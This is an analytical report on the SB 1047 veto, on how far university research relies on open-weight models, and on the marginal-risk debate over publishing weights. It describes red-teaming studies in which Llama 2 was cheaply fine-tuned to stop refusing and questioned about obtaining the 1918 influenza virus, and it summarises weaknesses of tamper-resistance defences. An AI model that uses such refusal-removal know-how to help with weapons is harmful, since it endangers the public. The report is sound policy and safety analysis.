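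On 15 August, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House urged Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, publicly opposed it the next day. In *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047* (2024, reproduced by Publicnow), she referred readers to Li's warning and said she wanted California to "enable small entrepreneurs and academia – not big tech – to dominate". Li had said the bill would hurt those same groups most.

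Lofgren wrote again on 19 August, this time jointly with Representative Anna Eshoo, to the speaker of the Assembly. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) welcomed the new amendments, especially the public reporting requirements, but still opposed the bill. They called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and again relied on academics, citing congressional testimony by the linguist Emily Bender. They also cited a paper by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe as evidence that AI safety researchers disagreed about basic definitions.

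Lofgren and Eshoo used another paper less carefully. They wrote that Rylan Schaeffer and two Stanford colleagues had "debunked" reports of emergent capabilities, meaning abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Schaeffer and his colleagues argued that many of these jumps result from all-or-nothing scoring and that progress looks gradual on finer measures. They did not show that the models lacked the abilities. If anything, gradual progress would make dangerous abilities easier to predict, which would help a law based on testing.

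### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. His main objection was that it covered models based on their cost and computing power rather than their actual risk. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of large systems.

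| Academic argument | Made by | In the veto message? |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold is a poor measure of danger | Li | Yes, but for different reasons |
| Regulate uses, not models | Ng, Ganguli | In part: he objected that the bill ignored where a system is used |
| The science of AI risk is too weak | University of California statement | In part: he wanted rules based on evidence |
| Developers can't answer for other people's misuse | Li, Ng | No |
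| A kill switch would harm open-source work | Li | No |
| Companies would stop publishing models | Li, Gonzalez, University of California statement | No |
| Academic research would suffer | Li, Gonzalez, William Wang | No |
| The state should act before a catastrophe | Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, Russell | Yes, but he rejected this bill |

Newsom left out the arguments most specific to universities. He praised California's "research and education institutions" and promised to work with academics on future legislation, but did not mention open models or researchers' access to them. The closest he came was to express a general concern about curtailing innovation.

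Newsom's criticism of the threshold could have worked against the universities. Li feared that the threshold would one day cover academic models. Newsom complained that it left out small models, and university labs train many small, specialised ones, in biology for example. A law that followed his reasoning and covered dangerous models of any size could have applied to labs that SB 1047 did not cover.

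Although Newsom vetoed the bill, he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He also thought a California-only approach might be warranted, whereas Lofgren and Eshoo had wanted the state to defer to Congress. Lofgren nevertheless commended the veto and repeated her view that rules on AI risk should rest on empirical data.

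### Academic influence and company influence

Companies made the open-source argument before most of the academics did. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* reports that Meta told Wiener in June that the bill would discourage releases of models like Llama. Li's op-ed followed in August. The professors may well have reached the same view independently, since many worked with these models. But a legislator who heard the argument in August could have got it from either group, and some professors, including Li and Stoica, had also co-founded companies.

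Business groups quickly cited the academics' opposition to the bill. The day after Li's op-ed appeared, CalChamber's *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation* promoted it to the Chamber's readers. Later in August, NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, and seven other organisations told Newsom that academics from "world-leading universities" opposed the bill. Their source was a web page by the Context Fund, one of the eight signatories. The page also collected comments from venture capitalists and start-up founders.

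NetChoice and its allies also quoted an academic finding that language models cannot acquire new skills independently and so pose no existential threat. Even if correct, the finding does not address the risk of people deliberately using a model to build a weapon, which the bill was meant to reduce.

The reasons for the changes to the bill's text are slightly easier to trace than the reasons for the veto. Brookings attributes the most significant August amendment, which stopped the attorney general from suing before harm had occurred or was imminent, to a request from Anthropic. It also thinks misreadings like the Caltech researchers' probably contributed to the removal of the reasonable assurance standard. Amendments clarified the shutdown duty about two weeks after Li and Lofgren complained about it, though Andreessen Horowitz had raised the same objection on 2 August.

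Professors, unlike companies, could offer evidence that opposition to the bill was more than commercial. Pelosi opposed it in the name of "academia – not big tech", and she could hardly have supported that position by citing Meta. The professors' criticism may have made it easier for Democrats to oppose a safety bill from their own party and for Newsom to veto it.

It is much less clear that anyone changed Newsom's mind. The Markup reports that at a symposium in May, a month before Meta's letter and about three months before Li's op-ed, he said legislators had to respond when inventors of AI such as Hinton called for regulation. He also warned them not to over-regulate or "chase a shiny object".

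## How far university research depends on open models

Li and the other professors who opposed SB 1047 warned that research would suffer if companies stopped publishing weights, but they seldom said which research. Some academic work does need weights, and no service that companies now offer can replace them. It is much less clear that this work needs the weights of the largest models, which were the only ones SB 1047 covered.

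### Research that needs the weights

The clearest case is mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from the calculations inside it. They record the numbers that pass between the model's layers as it processes a sentence, change some of them and see how the output changes. They can't do this through a company's service, which returns only text. An example of this research is *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026), which uses 18 checkpoints from the Ministral, Qwen and Llama families. They come in sets of three: a model fresh from pre-training, a version trained to follow instructions and a version trained to reason. Companies that sell closed models rarely offer the version fresh from pre-training.

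Research on fine-tuning depends less clearly on open models, because some companies let customers fine-tune closed ones. But the company chooses the method and keeps the result, so this is no use to someone studying the methods. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compares ways of teaching open models Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia. Some adjust every parameter and others only a few, so the researchers needed to control the training itself.

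Much safety research also depends on open-weight models. The main danger of these models is that fine-tuning can remove their refusals, and academics need the weights to test whether this attack works on a given model and whether a defence stops it.

Exact replication matters even to researchers who only want a model's answers. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) examined 56,800 papers from five AI conferences and found that the share of empirical papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. But even with open code and data, nobody can rerun an experiment that queries a closed model its developer has since retired.

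### The case against closed models in science

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that closed models are "generally unsuitable" for research that evaluates, compares or tries to explain models.

One problem for researchers is that closed models change, sometimes without notice. Michaelov and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at recognising prime numbers varied by up to 60% between March and June 2023. OpenAI has since withdrawn both of the GPT-3.5 versions in that study. A researcher who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using the same version.

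The company behind a closed service may also add hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator to the language model. If one service beats another at arithmetic, an outsider can't tell whether its model is better or it just has a calculator.

Finally, a closed service withholds information that many tests require. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and researchers often want to compare two of these. In one of the paper's examples, Marissa has forgotten her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with something to replace it. "Leaves" is an unlikely word here but physically possible, while "water" is impossible. If the model gives "leaves" the higher probability, it has picked up something about the physical world. Asking the model to choose between the two is a different kind of test, which tends to favour larger and more heavily fine-tuned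 models. Some services provide a few probabilities, but Michaelov and colleagues knew of none since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both now withdrawn, that gave the probability of whatever word a researcher chose.

Their conclusions vary by the aim of the research:

| Aim | Through a company's service | With open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Enough | Enough |
| Produce answers that people can check, such as proofs | Enough | Enough |
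| Measure how a model behaves | Only in principle | Enough |
| Compare models | Only in principle | Enough |
| Explain behaviour from a model's outputs | Only in principle | Enough |
| Explain behaviour from a model's internal workings | Not possible | Sometimes; may also need training data or code |

One of the ten authors works at EleutherAI, which made one of the open models the paper recommends. The argument is still sound for research on language models themselves, but it is much weaker for a chemist who uses a model as a tool and checks the results. Michaelov and colleagues also accept that closed products are often the right thing to study in research on how chatbots affect their users.

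A company could deal with most of these objections without publishing any weights if it promised to keep old versions running and let researchers query the bare model. It could also let them examine the model's internal states. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research service, already offers this free for widely used open models, which it runs on its own computers, and Europe has a counterpart. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no company that did this for a closed model. Their paper makes a good case that researchers need more access than companies now sell, but publishing the weights is only one way to provide it.

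### Why weights may not be enough

James Landay of Stanford HAI thinks even open weights fall well short of what science needs. In an interview with the institute, he said that open weights let people run a model, while open source also lets them judge whether to trust it, improve it and build on it. His standard is the "Open Science" class of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which requires developers to release the code, the tools and either the training data or an account of the data that outsiders can audit.

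Landay lists research that can't be done with the weights alone, such as studying how training data shapes a model's cultural assumptions, or auditing how fairly the data represents different populations. Michaelov and colleagues add a more routine problem. If a test's questions were in the training data, a high score may only mean that the model has memorised the answers, and a researcher who can't search the data may never find out. Landay also mentions testing new designs at the scale where new behaviour appears, but this is a weaker example because the main obstacle for a university is computing power.

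Michaelov and colleagues name Pythia, SmolLM and Olmo, the Ai2 family to which Olmicro belongs, as fully open models. Small ones are also getting cheap to make. According to its full title, *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a two-billion-parameter model trained on a gaming graphics card, the RTX 5090, for less than $5,090. All of these models are far smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Landay wants universities to build leading-edge systems themselves, which would take far more public computing than they have.

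His argument poses problems for both sides. He sympathises with the companies that warned Washington against restricting open-weight models, and he thinks closed models concentrate too much power in a few firms. But if good science requires the training data, then Llama, the model family academics most feared losing in 2024, was already inadequate for much of it, because Meta never released Llama 3.1's training data. Olmicro would be a better model for many of these projects, and SB 1047 would not have applied to it.

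### What researchers actually use

The best evidence on use comes from *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) by Zackary Dunivin, a social scientist at the University of Stuttgart. Dunivin searched the full text of 21 million scientific articles for the names of language models. Some of these names are ambiguous. "Solar", for example, is a language model, but the word usually means something else in a paper about energy. Dunivin trained one classifier to decide whether an ambiguous name referred to a model, and another to decide whether the paper used the model or only mentioned it.

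Dunivin checked a DeepSeek language model against 150 hand-coded passages for each task, then used it to label the training examples for both classifiers. The classifiers matched the model's labels about nine times in ten. A third classifier removed statements in which authors disclose using a tool such as ChatGPT to tidy their prose. That left 157,446 papers, published between January 2023 and June 2026, whose authors had used a language model in the research itself.

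About 40% of these papers used a single model family, which Dunivin treats as a rough sign of applied work. The rest used several, often because they were comparing models. The results for the first half of 2026 were:

| Model family | Papers using one family | Papers using several |
|---|---|---|
| Any open-weight family | 44.0% | 87.2% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama (Meta) | 8.6% | 41.3% |
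| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Gemma (Google) | 1.9% | 14.6% |
| Mistral | 0.8% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | 0.1% | 4.8% |

OpenAI's closed GPT models were still the most common choice, but their share of single-family papers had fallen from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2%. Much of that lost share went to Qwen. Llama's share of single-family papers peaked at 12.0% in 2025, and its share of the comparisons fell from 58.7% in 2024 to 41.3%. Mistral, the main European family, dropped from 20.6% to 12.1% of the comparisons over the same two years.

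Researchers at Chinese institutions account for about 44% of the growth in open-weight use since 2023, but wrote about a quarter of the 2026 papers. After adjustment for date and field, they had 2.23 times the odds of choosing an open-weight model. They favored Chinese models in particular. Dunivin's adjusted estimates for 2026 show that 37.1% of single-family papers from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model and 15.0% used another open-weight model. For papers with no visible link to China, the figures were 9.2% and 18.5%. Dunivin concludes that scientists are not turning to openness as such. Access may be part of the explanation, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, but Dunivin could not separate its effect from those of price, performance or language.

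The last two figures add up to about 28%, which is probably a better guide to American and European universities than the headline 44.0%. It is still a rough guide, because Dunivin knew the authors' countries for only about 40% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen alone, and the study does not separate universities from companies.

Using an open model also doesn't prove that a researcher needed one. Someone who chose Qwen because it was cheap might manage well with GPT, and a paper that compares ten models counts towards the 87.2% if only one of them is open. Conversely, some researchers who used GPT may have wanted an open model but lacked the hardware to run one. The biggest gap for the dispute over release restrictions is that Dunivin counted model families, not sizes. Qwen models range from 0.6 billion parameters, small enough for a phone, to 2.4 trillion.

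### Access without weights

Researchers who lost access to open models could turn to closed ones, and companies have made this easier. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026) reports that OpenAI will give 100,000 researchers free access to ChatGPT's advanced features, starting with 10,000 at a limited number of universities. OpenAI also offers researchers up to $1,000 of credits, valid for twelve months, according to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. Anthropic gives credits to scientific projects, particularly in biology.

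These programmes help people who need a capable assistant or want to test a model from the outside, but not those who study a model's internals. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined ten academic access programmes run by companies, universities and public bodies. Eight provided credits or user accounts, one provided computing time and one provided a mixture. None provided a closed model's weights. Six did not state how long access would last, which is a problem for anyone planning a three-year doctorate around it.

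Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, also describes winning a 25-person workspace and asking a university's IT department for permission to use it. Eighteen days later, the department still had not given a substantive answer. This is a single case, and the delay came from the university, not the company.

Relying on a provider also limits an outside tester's independence. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government AI safety institutes. Evaluators who designed a test but did not control the computers, funding or model access had at most partial independence. In a 2025 exercise, for example, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but the published record does not show them running any models. Open weights would have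 solved only part of that problem, because somebody would still have had to pay for the computers.

Companies can also ban or sue people who test their models without permission. According to the Federation of American Scientists, leading developers' terms of service prohibited safety research, and in March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a "safe harbor", a promise not to punish good-faith testing. A Stanford HAI brief found that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection.

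HackerOne (2026), which runs schemes for reporting software flaws, has since published a standard promise for developers. Those who adopt it agree to treat good-faith research as authorised, take no legal action against it and grant limited exemptions from their terms of service. The promise is voluntary and covers only the adopter's own systems. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control. OpenAI selects and commissions its own network of outside testers, some of whom may work as little as five to ten hours a year.

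Academics have good reason to want a safe harbour, which would make it less risky to look for flaws in closed models, but they would still have only the access the service provides. Companies could give selected evaluators deeper access, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out options for how far evaluators can probe a model, what the company tells them about it and how much time they have. This might suit a small number of expert teams, but it would not help a graduate student who wants to test an idea immediately and can currently do so by downloading an open model.

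### Small models or frontier models?

Most of that student's options are small models, because university labs have limited hardware. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which the typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics processors at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about three trillion parameters, which take up 1.5 terabytes even when compressed to half a byte each. A lab would need at least 19 of Nvidia's H100 chips just to hold the model in memory, and many more to fine-tune it.

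The Bashkir researchers described above could not load a model larger than about 14 billion parameters, even with compression, and could not fully fine-tune one larger than 2.7 billion. The largest model in the brain-organisation paper also had 14 billion parameters. By the standard estimate, a model of that size would have to be trained on about 1,200 trillion tokens to reach SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations, about 76 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

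Small models also account for most downloads. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models and found that those with fewer than 10 billion parameters made up roughly three-quarters of downloads. These figures include non-academic users, and automated systems inflate them by repeatedly downloading the same small model. Still, Dunivin found only 19 papers in the first half of 2026 that relied on Kimi alone, out of 16,125 that relied on a single model family. The Kimi count will probably rise, since papers appear months after the work is done and Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 only in July.

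Small models arguably depend on large ones. Three of the models in the brain-organisation paper are versions of Qwen and Llama that DeepSeek trained on answers from R1, its much larger open-weight model. If companies stopped publishing their large models, outsiders would have less to build small ones from. But companies can keep their best models closed and still publish smaller ones, as Google and OpenAI do. Universities would then rely on companies continuing to publish small models.

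Some research does need frontier weights. Michaelov and colleagues note that a model's performance and internal workings can change abruptly with further training, so a result from a model with seven billion parameters may not hold for one with three trillion. Researchers who want to know how the most capable models work, or how well their safeguards resist tampering, eventually have to examine one, and few academics can do this today. This research may matter more for safety than its share of papers suggests, and it is the research universities would have been most likely to lose under SB 1047.

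University research therefore depends heavily on open models, but there is little evidence that it depends on open frontier models. Li's "death knell" was too strong for a bill that did not restrict small models. Some officials in Washington have considered a rule against Chinese models of every size. The phrase would fit that rule better, because researchers now use Qwen more than any other open model family.

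## The argument from marginal risk

Universities might get by without the largest open-weight models, but a restriction still has to prevent some harm to be worth its cost. Many academics doubted that restrictions on open weights would do so. Their main theoretical argument goes roughly like this:

1. Restricting the publication of weights can prevent only the harm that publication adds.
2. Measuring that addition means comparing an open-weight model with closed models and with older technology, such as web search.
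3. For several kinds of misuse, the evidence that open weights add much harm is weak.
4. Governments should therefore not restrict open weights unless better evidence appears.

Marginal risk is the added harm from releasing a model. The Stanford policy brief of December 2023 recommended thinking in these terms, according to Basdevant and colleagues. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned that advice into a procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Just over half of the paper's 25 authors worked at universities. Others worked at GitHub, Hugging Face, Meta and Mozilla AI, which had their own reasons to defend open release.

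The conclusion depends on who bears the burden of proof and how much proof is needed, and people who agree on all the evidence can still disagree about this. Kapoor and colleagues put the burden on governments, writing that policies which weigh heavily on open developers need "sufficient justification". The four professors who backed SB 1047 thought probable risks were enough to justify precautions, even without proof.

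Supporters of regulation also used the concept of marginal risk. SB 1047 applied it by making an exception for information that was easy to find elsewhere.

### Six steps, applied to finding software flaws

Kapoor and colleagues borrowed their method from computer security. One of their examples is automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find flaws in other software.

1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Here they could be lone hackers, small groups or governments.
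2. Assess the risk that exists without open-weight models. Attackers already had an advantage, because they need only one flaw while defenders have to worry about all of them. They also had good tools. Fuzzers, for instance, feed a program large amounts of odd input until something breaks.
3. Assess the existing defences. Defenders can run the same tools first and repair what they find. Many companies pay outsiders to report flaws, and careful ones build several layers of protection so that one flaw is not enough.
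4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used open-weight models for this purpose. Sellers on the dark web advertised AI tools for it, but it was unclear whether these ran on open-weight models.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against any added risk. Language models help defenders as well. Researchers had used them to make a fuzzer check more of a program's code, and Google used them to explain what malicious files do.
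6. State the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and spend money on using them. They also assumed that more capable models would not shift the balance dramatically towards attackers.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low, partly because, in their view, closed models are less of a safeguard here than they seem. A closed model's developer can monitor requests, but a programmer checking code and an attacker studying it may ask the same question. When Kapoor and colleagues showed ChatGPT and Llama 2 some code with a known flaw, both spotted it.

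That result dates from February 2024, and its assumption about the balance between attack and defence needs to be re-examined. Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents can find previously unknown software flaws, and that AI companies have seen state-linked groups use AI in cyber operations. AI has helped defenders too. Google's Big Sleep agent reportedly helped to stop an attack that relied on one such flaw. None of this shows that open weights in particular have made things worse, but the 2024 result can't be assumed to hold for today's models.

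Using the same six steps, Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people, because users had fine-tuned open image models to depict specific individuals and had already harmed many of them. Yet they did not think that limiting the spread of the underlying models would generally work, since many of these models could run on a phone or laptop. A high marginal risk is therefore not enough to justify a restriction that would be ineffective. Kapoor and colleagues preferred action against people who distribute the images or the models tailored to make them.

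Kapoor and colleagues based the claim that evidence was weak on a review of seven studies, each on a different kind of misuse. They judged the risk analysis incomplete in six, but noted that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed. They also acknowledged that their framework could not weigh risks against benefits or account for unforeseen dangers. They left out scenarios in which AI systems escape human control, which are among those safety advocates fear most.

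### The NTIA consultation

President Biden's October 2023 order required the Commerce Department to report on the risks and benefits of open weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which prepared the report, asked academics, companies and civil society for their views in February 2024 and received 332 comments.

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* appeared on 30 July 2024, a week before Fei-Fei Li's op-ed against SB 1047. NTIA wrote that commenters "generally agreed" on analysing marginal risks and benefits, but a commenter could accept that method and still want restrictions.

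NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met these conditions:

- Publishing the weights makes the risk greater than keeping them closed would.
- Large general-purpose models make it greater than smaller AI models or other technology, such as search engines, already do.
- Future open-weight models will make it greater than the ones already available. NTIA considered this most relevant to policies that restrict publication, because no such policy can recall older weights.

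NTIA found that no model of the time, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than information on the internet did. It called the marginal risk of cyberattacks "unclear" and thought that phishing and similar tricks might be the most significant part of that risk in the near term.

NTIA concluded that the evidence was not strong enough to justify restrictions on open models or to rule out restrictions permanently. It advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence, then act if necessary, possibly by limiting access to models.

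This was a success for the academics' argument, but not a case against SB 1047. The bill put duties on developers of both open and closed models, and NTIA suggested that the government might compel audits and disclosures where appropriate. NTIA also warned that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to publish another.

### Small increases add up

Bengio and colleagues object that releases which each add an acceptable amount of risk can together add a great deal. Suppose that every new release raises the risk of some harm by 5% over its previous level. After ten releases the risk has grown by a factor of:

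1.05^10 ≈ 1.63

It is now 63% higher, although nobody ever approved an increase of more than 5%.

The 5% is only an illustration, and the calculation works only if every release gives attackers some new help. Ten models that give an attacker the same help are not much worse than one. Defences may also improve. If they cut the risk by 5% after each release, the total after ten releases would be about 2.5% lower than at the start. The arithmetic doesn't show that total risk is rising, only that someone has to keep track of the total, which case-by-case decisions don't do.

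How much a percentage increase in risk matters also depends on the baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) accepts marginal risk as a measure for existing dangers such as cyberattacks, but recommends stating it in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

### A baseline that moves

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, explain that a developer can compare its model with a world without modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available. Under the second baseline, every release raises the level of risk against which developers judge the next one. Alaga and Chen found that developers did not consistently specify in their safety policies which baseline they used. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares the rising baseline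 to the story of the frog in slowly heating water, because total risk can rise without anyone noticing.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge open-weight releases against earlier ones, as NTIA proposed doing. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they seem. Officials have to compare a release with what people can already download to know whether blocking it would help, but they need a fixed baseline to decide how much risk to tolerate overall.

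Competition makes the problem worse. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, by the research group GovAI, reports that some companies' safety policies let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. GovAI considers marginal risk a sensible approach in general, while a forum post called *marginal risk is bs* rejects it outright. In the comments, one participant imagines three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 99.2%. If one developer stopped, it would still be 96%, so each could truthfully say that it adds only about three percentage points.

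A fixed baseline is possible, at least for some risks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) first estimated the risk of particular attacks, such as ransomware against a small business, assuming that attackers got no significant help from AI. It then estimated how much the risk would grow if all the attackers made full use of AI. This baseline does not rise with each new model. But comparing against it measures the risk added by AI as a whole, while the academics asked how much risk open-weight models add beyond that of closed models.

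### Deciding before the evidence arrives

Nobody can recall published weights, so a regulator that allows the release of a dangerous model can't reverse the decision when the evidence comes in. If it delays a harmless model, researchers lose some months of work with it. This difference is a good reason to require testing before release, but a weaker reason for a long ban, because delay also does harm, for example by preventing defensive uses and safety research.

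NTIA admitted that the evidence for restricting a model might arrive only after its developer had released it. Its partial solution was to watch closed models, since open ones would probably match them within months or years. That seemed reasonable in 2024, but Epoch AI now puts the average gap at four months, and officials would have to notice a danger, confirm it and make a rule in that time. California's legislature took more than six months just to pass SB 1047.

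Kapoor and colleagues wrote that research was "insufficient to effectively characterize the marginal risk" of open models, which is different from finding that the risk is low. They recommended more research, which developers were well placed to do.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, read the documentation for ten of the most popular open-weight language models of 2025, each from a different organisation. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what its model could do after deliberate tampering. Six of the ten developers mentioned filtering their training data for safety, and two of those gave it no more than three sentences. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering. The other developers may have done more than they documented, but outsiders can't use unpublished tests to judge marginal risk.

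### Where the argument stands in 2026

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a "high-level consensus" that people should judge openness by its marginal risk. A year later, Bengio and colleagues called this "one approach" and stressed how complicated it is in practice.

The comparison with closed models has also changed as those models have become more capable. When NTIA wrote its report, neither open nor closed models gave more help with weapons than the internet did, so it mattered little that users could strip an open model's safeguards. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would give meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. A skilled user could remove such safeguards from an open-weight model with the same abilities, so for that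 model the comparison is now a reason for caution.

In August 2026, Casper and colleagues still thought it unclear how much risk open-weight models add beyond that of closed ones. Their paper's 22 authors include four from the Kapoor paper and also Elizabeth Seger, who had argued for restricting access to some open models. Yoshua Bengio and two researchers from the Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored SB 1047, were also co-authors.

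They did not try to settle whether developers should publish weights. Instead they listed 16 technical problems that make publication risky, in five areas:

- filtering dangerous material out of training data
- training models to resist tampering
- testing models after tampering
- releasing models in stages
- tracing copies and altered versions

Progress on these problems would make it easier to publish weights safely, but they are far from solved. Inventors of tamper-resistant training often report that their models withstand fine-tuning on thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attack these models, the best withstand only several hundred steps of fine-tuning, where each step is one update to the weights. Even a defence that survived thousands of steps might take an attacker only a few minutes and tens of dollars to break. Filtering the training data works better, but a model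 that never learned about biological threats can still answer questions about them if someone gives it a relevant textbook.

Some open developers have started to write rules for themselves. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* in November for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that makes the open-weight GLM models. They use marginal risk to decide how much checking a release needs:

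| Compared with the best closed models | Checks before and after release |
|---|---|
| More capable | The most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring |
| About equal | Standard tests and shared safety guidance |
| Well below | Simplified tests and self-regulation |

Tse and colleagues also accept much of what the critics say. They want developers to test the most dangerous version of a model that a well-resourced attacker could make, and to set a lower threshold for dangerous abilities in open models than in closed ones. They also recommend regular reviews of cumulative risk. Z.AI has a commercial interest in rules that let it keep publishing, but it has accepted some delay. With GLM-5.3, it let vetted security partners test the model first, then widened access, and published the weights only after the safety evaluations.

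Most models that university labs can run are far less capable than the best closed models, so they would need only simplified tests under this scheme. Marginal risk is still a good argument against restricting them. It is a much weaker defence for a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer would first have to show what it could do after an attacker modified it.

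## Academic criticism of the misuse studies

Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven misuse studies, of which the one on biological weapons matters most to the dispute over open weights. A successful attack could kill millions of people, so even a slightly higher chance of one might justify a restriction. Kevin Esvelt, the biologist whom Wiener later cited in defence of SB 1047, conceived both this study and an earlier exercise that safety advocates often cited. Both came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), so academics produced the disputed evidence as well as much of the criticism of it.

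### The MIT exercises

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes the first exercise, which took place in a class. Three groups of three or four non-scientists had one hour to find out whether chatbots could help them cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate viruses and outlined how researchers obtain such viruses. Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots would make pandemic viruses widely accessible, even to people with little laboratory training, as soon as scientists identified credible ones.

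Soice and colleagues admitted that their exercise was "not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments". Every group had chatbots, and the students could also use search engines on their own devices, so nobody can tell what the chatbots contributed. The exercise also did not separate open models from closed ones. Soice and colleagues recommended outside testing before release, removing the most dangerous publications from training data, and screening all orders for synthetic DNA, but they did not recommend keeping weights private.

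The second exercise, four months later, was about open weights. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, asked 17 people to question two versions of Llama 2 70B about how to obtain the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic. The researchers chose this virus partly because most people now have some immunity to its descendants. One version was the chat model as Meta released it, and the other, nicknamed "Spicy", was a copy fine-tuned to stop refusing. Participants had one to three hours and were told to make their pretended bad intentions obvious.

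Meta's version refused almost every openly malicious request, while Spicy, the uncensored version, nearly always tried to answer. Nobody obtained all the information they would have needed, though one person came close. Spicy cost about $200 to create, compared with roughly $5 million to train the original.

Gopal and colleagues concluded that publishing the weights of more capable future models would spread the ability to acquire biological weapons, however good the safeguards. They proposed that any developer who published weights, or failed to keep them secure, should pay for a catastrophe the model contributed to, regardless of who caused it. This standard was much stricter than the one in SB 1047, which required developers to take reasonable care.

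### No comparison with a search engine

The second exercise compared a model that refused with one that complied. The comparison is good evidence that people can remove refusals cheaply, which hardly anyone now disputes. But it can't show whether the compliant model was more useful to an attacker than a search engine, because no group had only a search engine. Kapoor and colleagues judged that the paper identified a threat but did not assess the risk that existed without open models or show that open models added to it.

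The blogger 1a3orn had already made this criticism at greater length in *Propaganda or Science*, in November 2023. The post checked the references on biological weapons in the GovAI paper by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, which had argued that some models would be too dangerous to publish. 1a3orn found no good evidence in any of the references that open models would add to the danger. Several led back to the MIT class exercise, which had no control group and which the Center for AI Safety had also cited in an overview of catastrophic risks. A policymaker who saw all these citations might have assumed that there were several experiments rather than one.

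In a comment on the essay, one of the hackathon paper's authors accepted that a comparison with Google would have made the study more rigorous, and that the paper did not show that current open models increased the risk from non-experts. The author still defended the claim about future models, arguing that a chatbot, unlike a search engine, works like a cheap expert tutor.

### Information that is already public

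Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that information about dangerous viruses is available online without any language model. Gopal and colleagues had used published sources to make the checklist they used to mark participants' progress. 1a3orn turned this point into a general rule, the "principle of substitution", which holds that a model adds to the danger only if it provides something people could not easily get elsewhere.

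Gopal and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They claimed only that language models make the information quicker to find and easier to understand, not that it was otherwise unattainable. This claim is reasonable, but 1a3orn responded by rewriting their paragraph with "Google search" in place of "LLMs". The new version made just as much sense, yet few people would ban search engines because of it. To justify treating the two differently, someone would have to measure how much time or skill a model saves, which the hackathon did not do.

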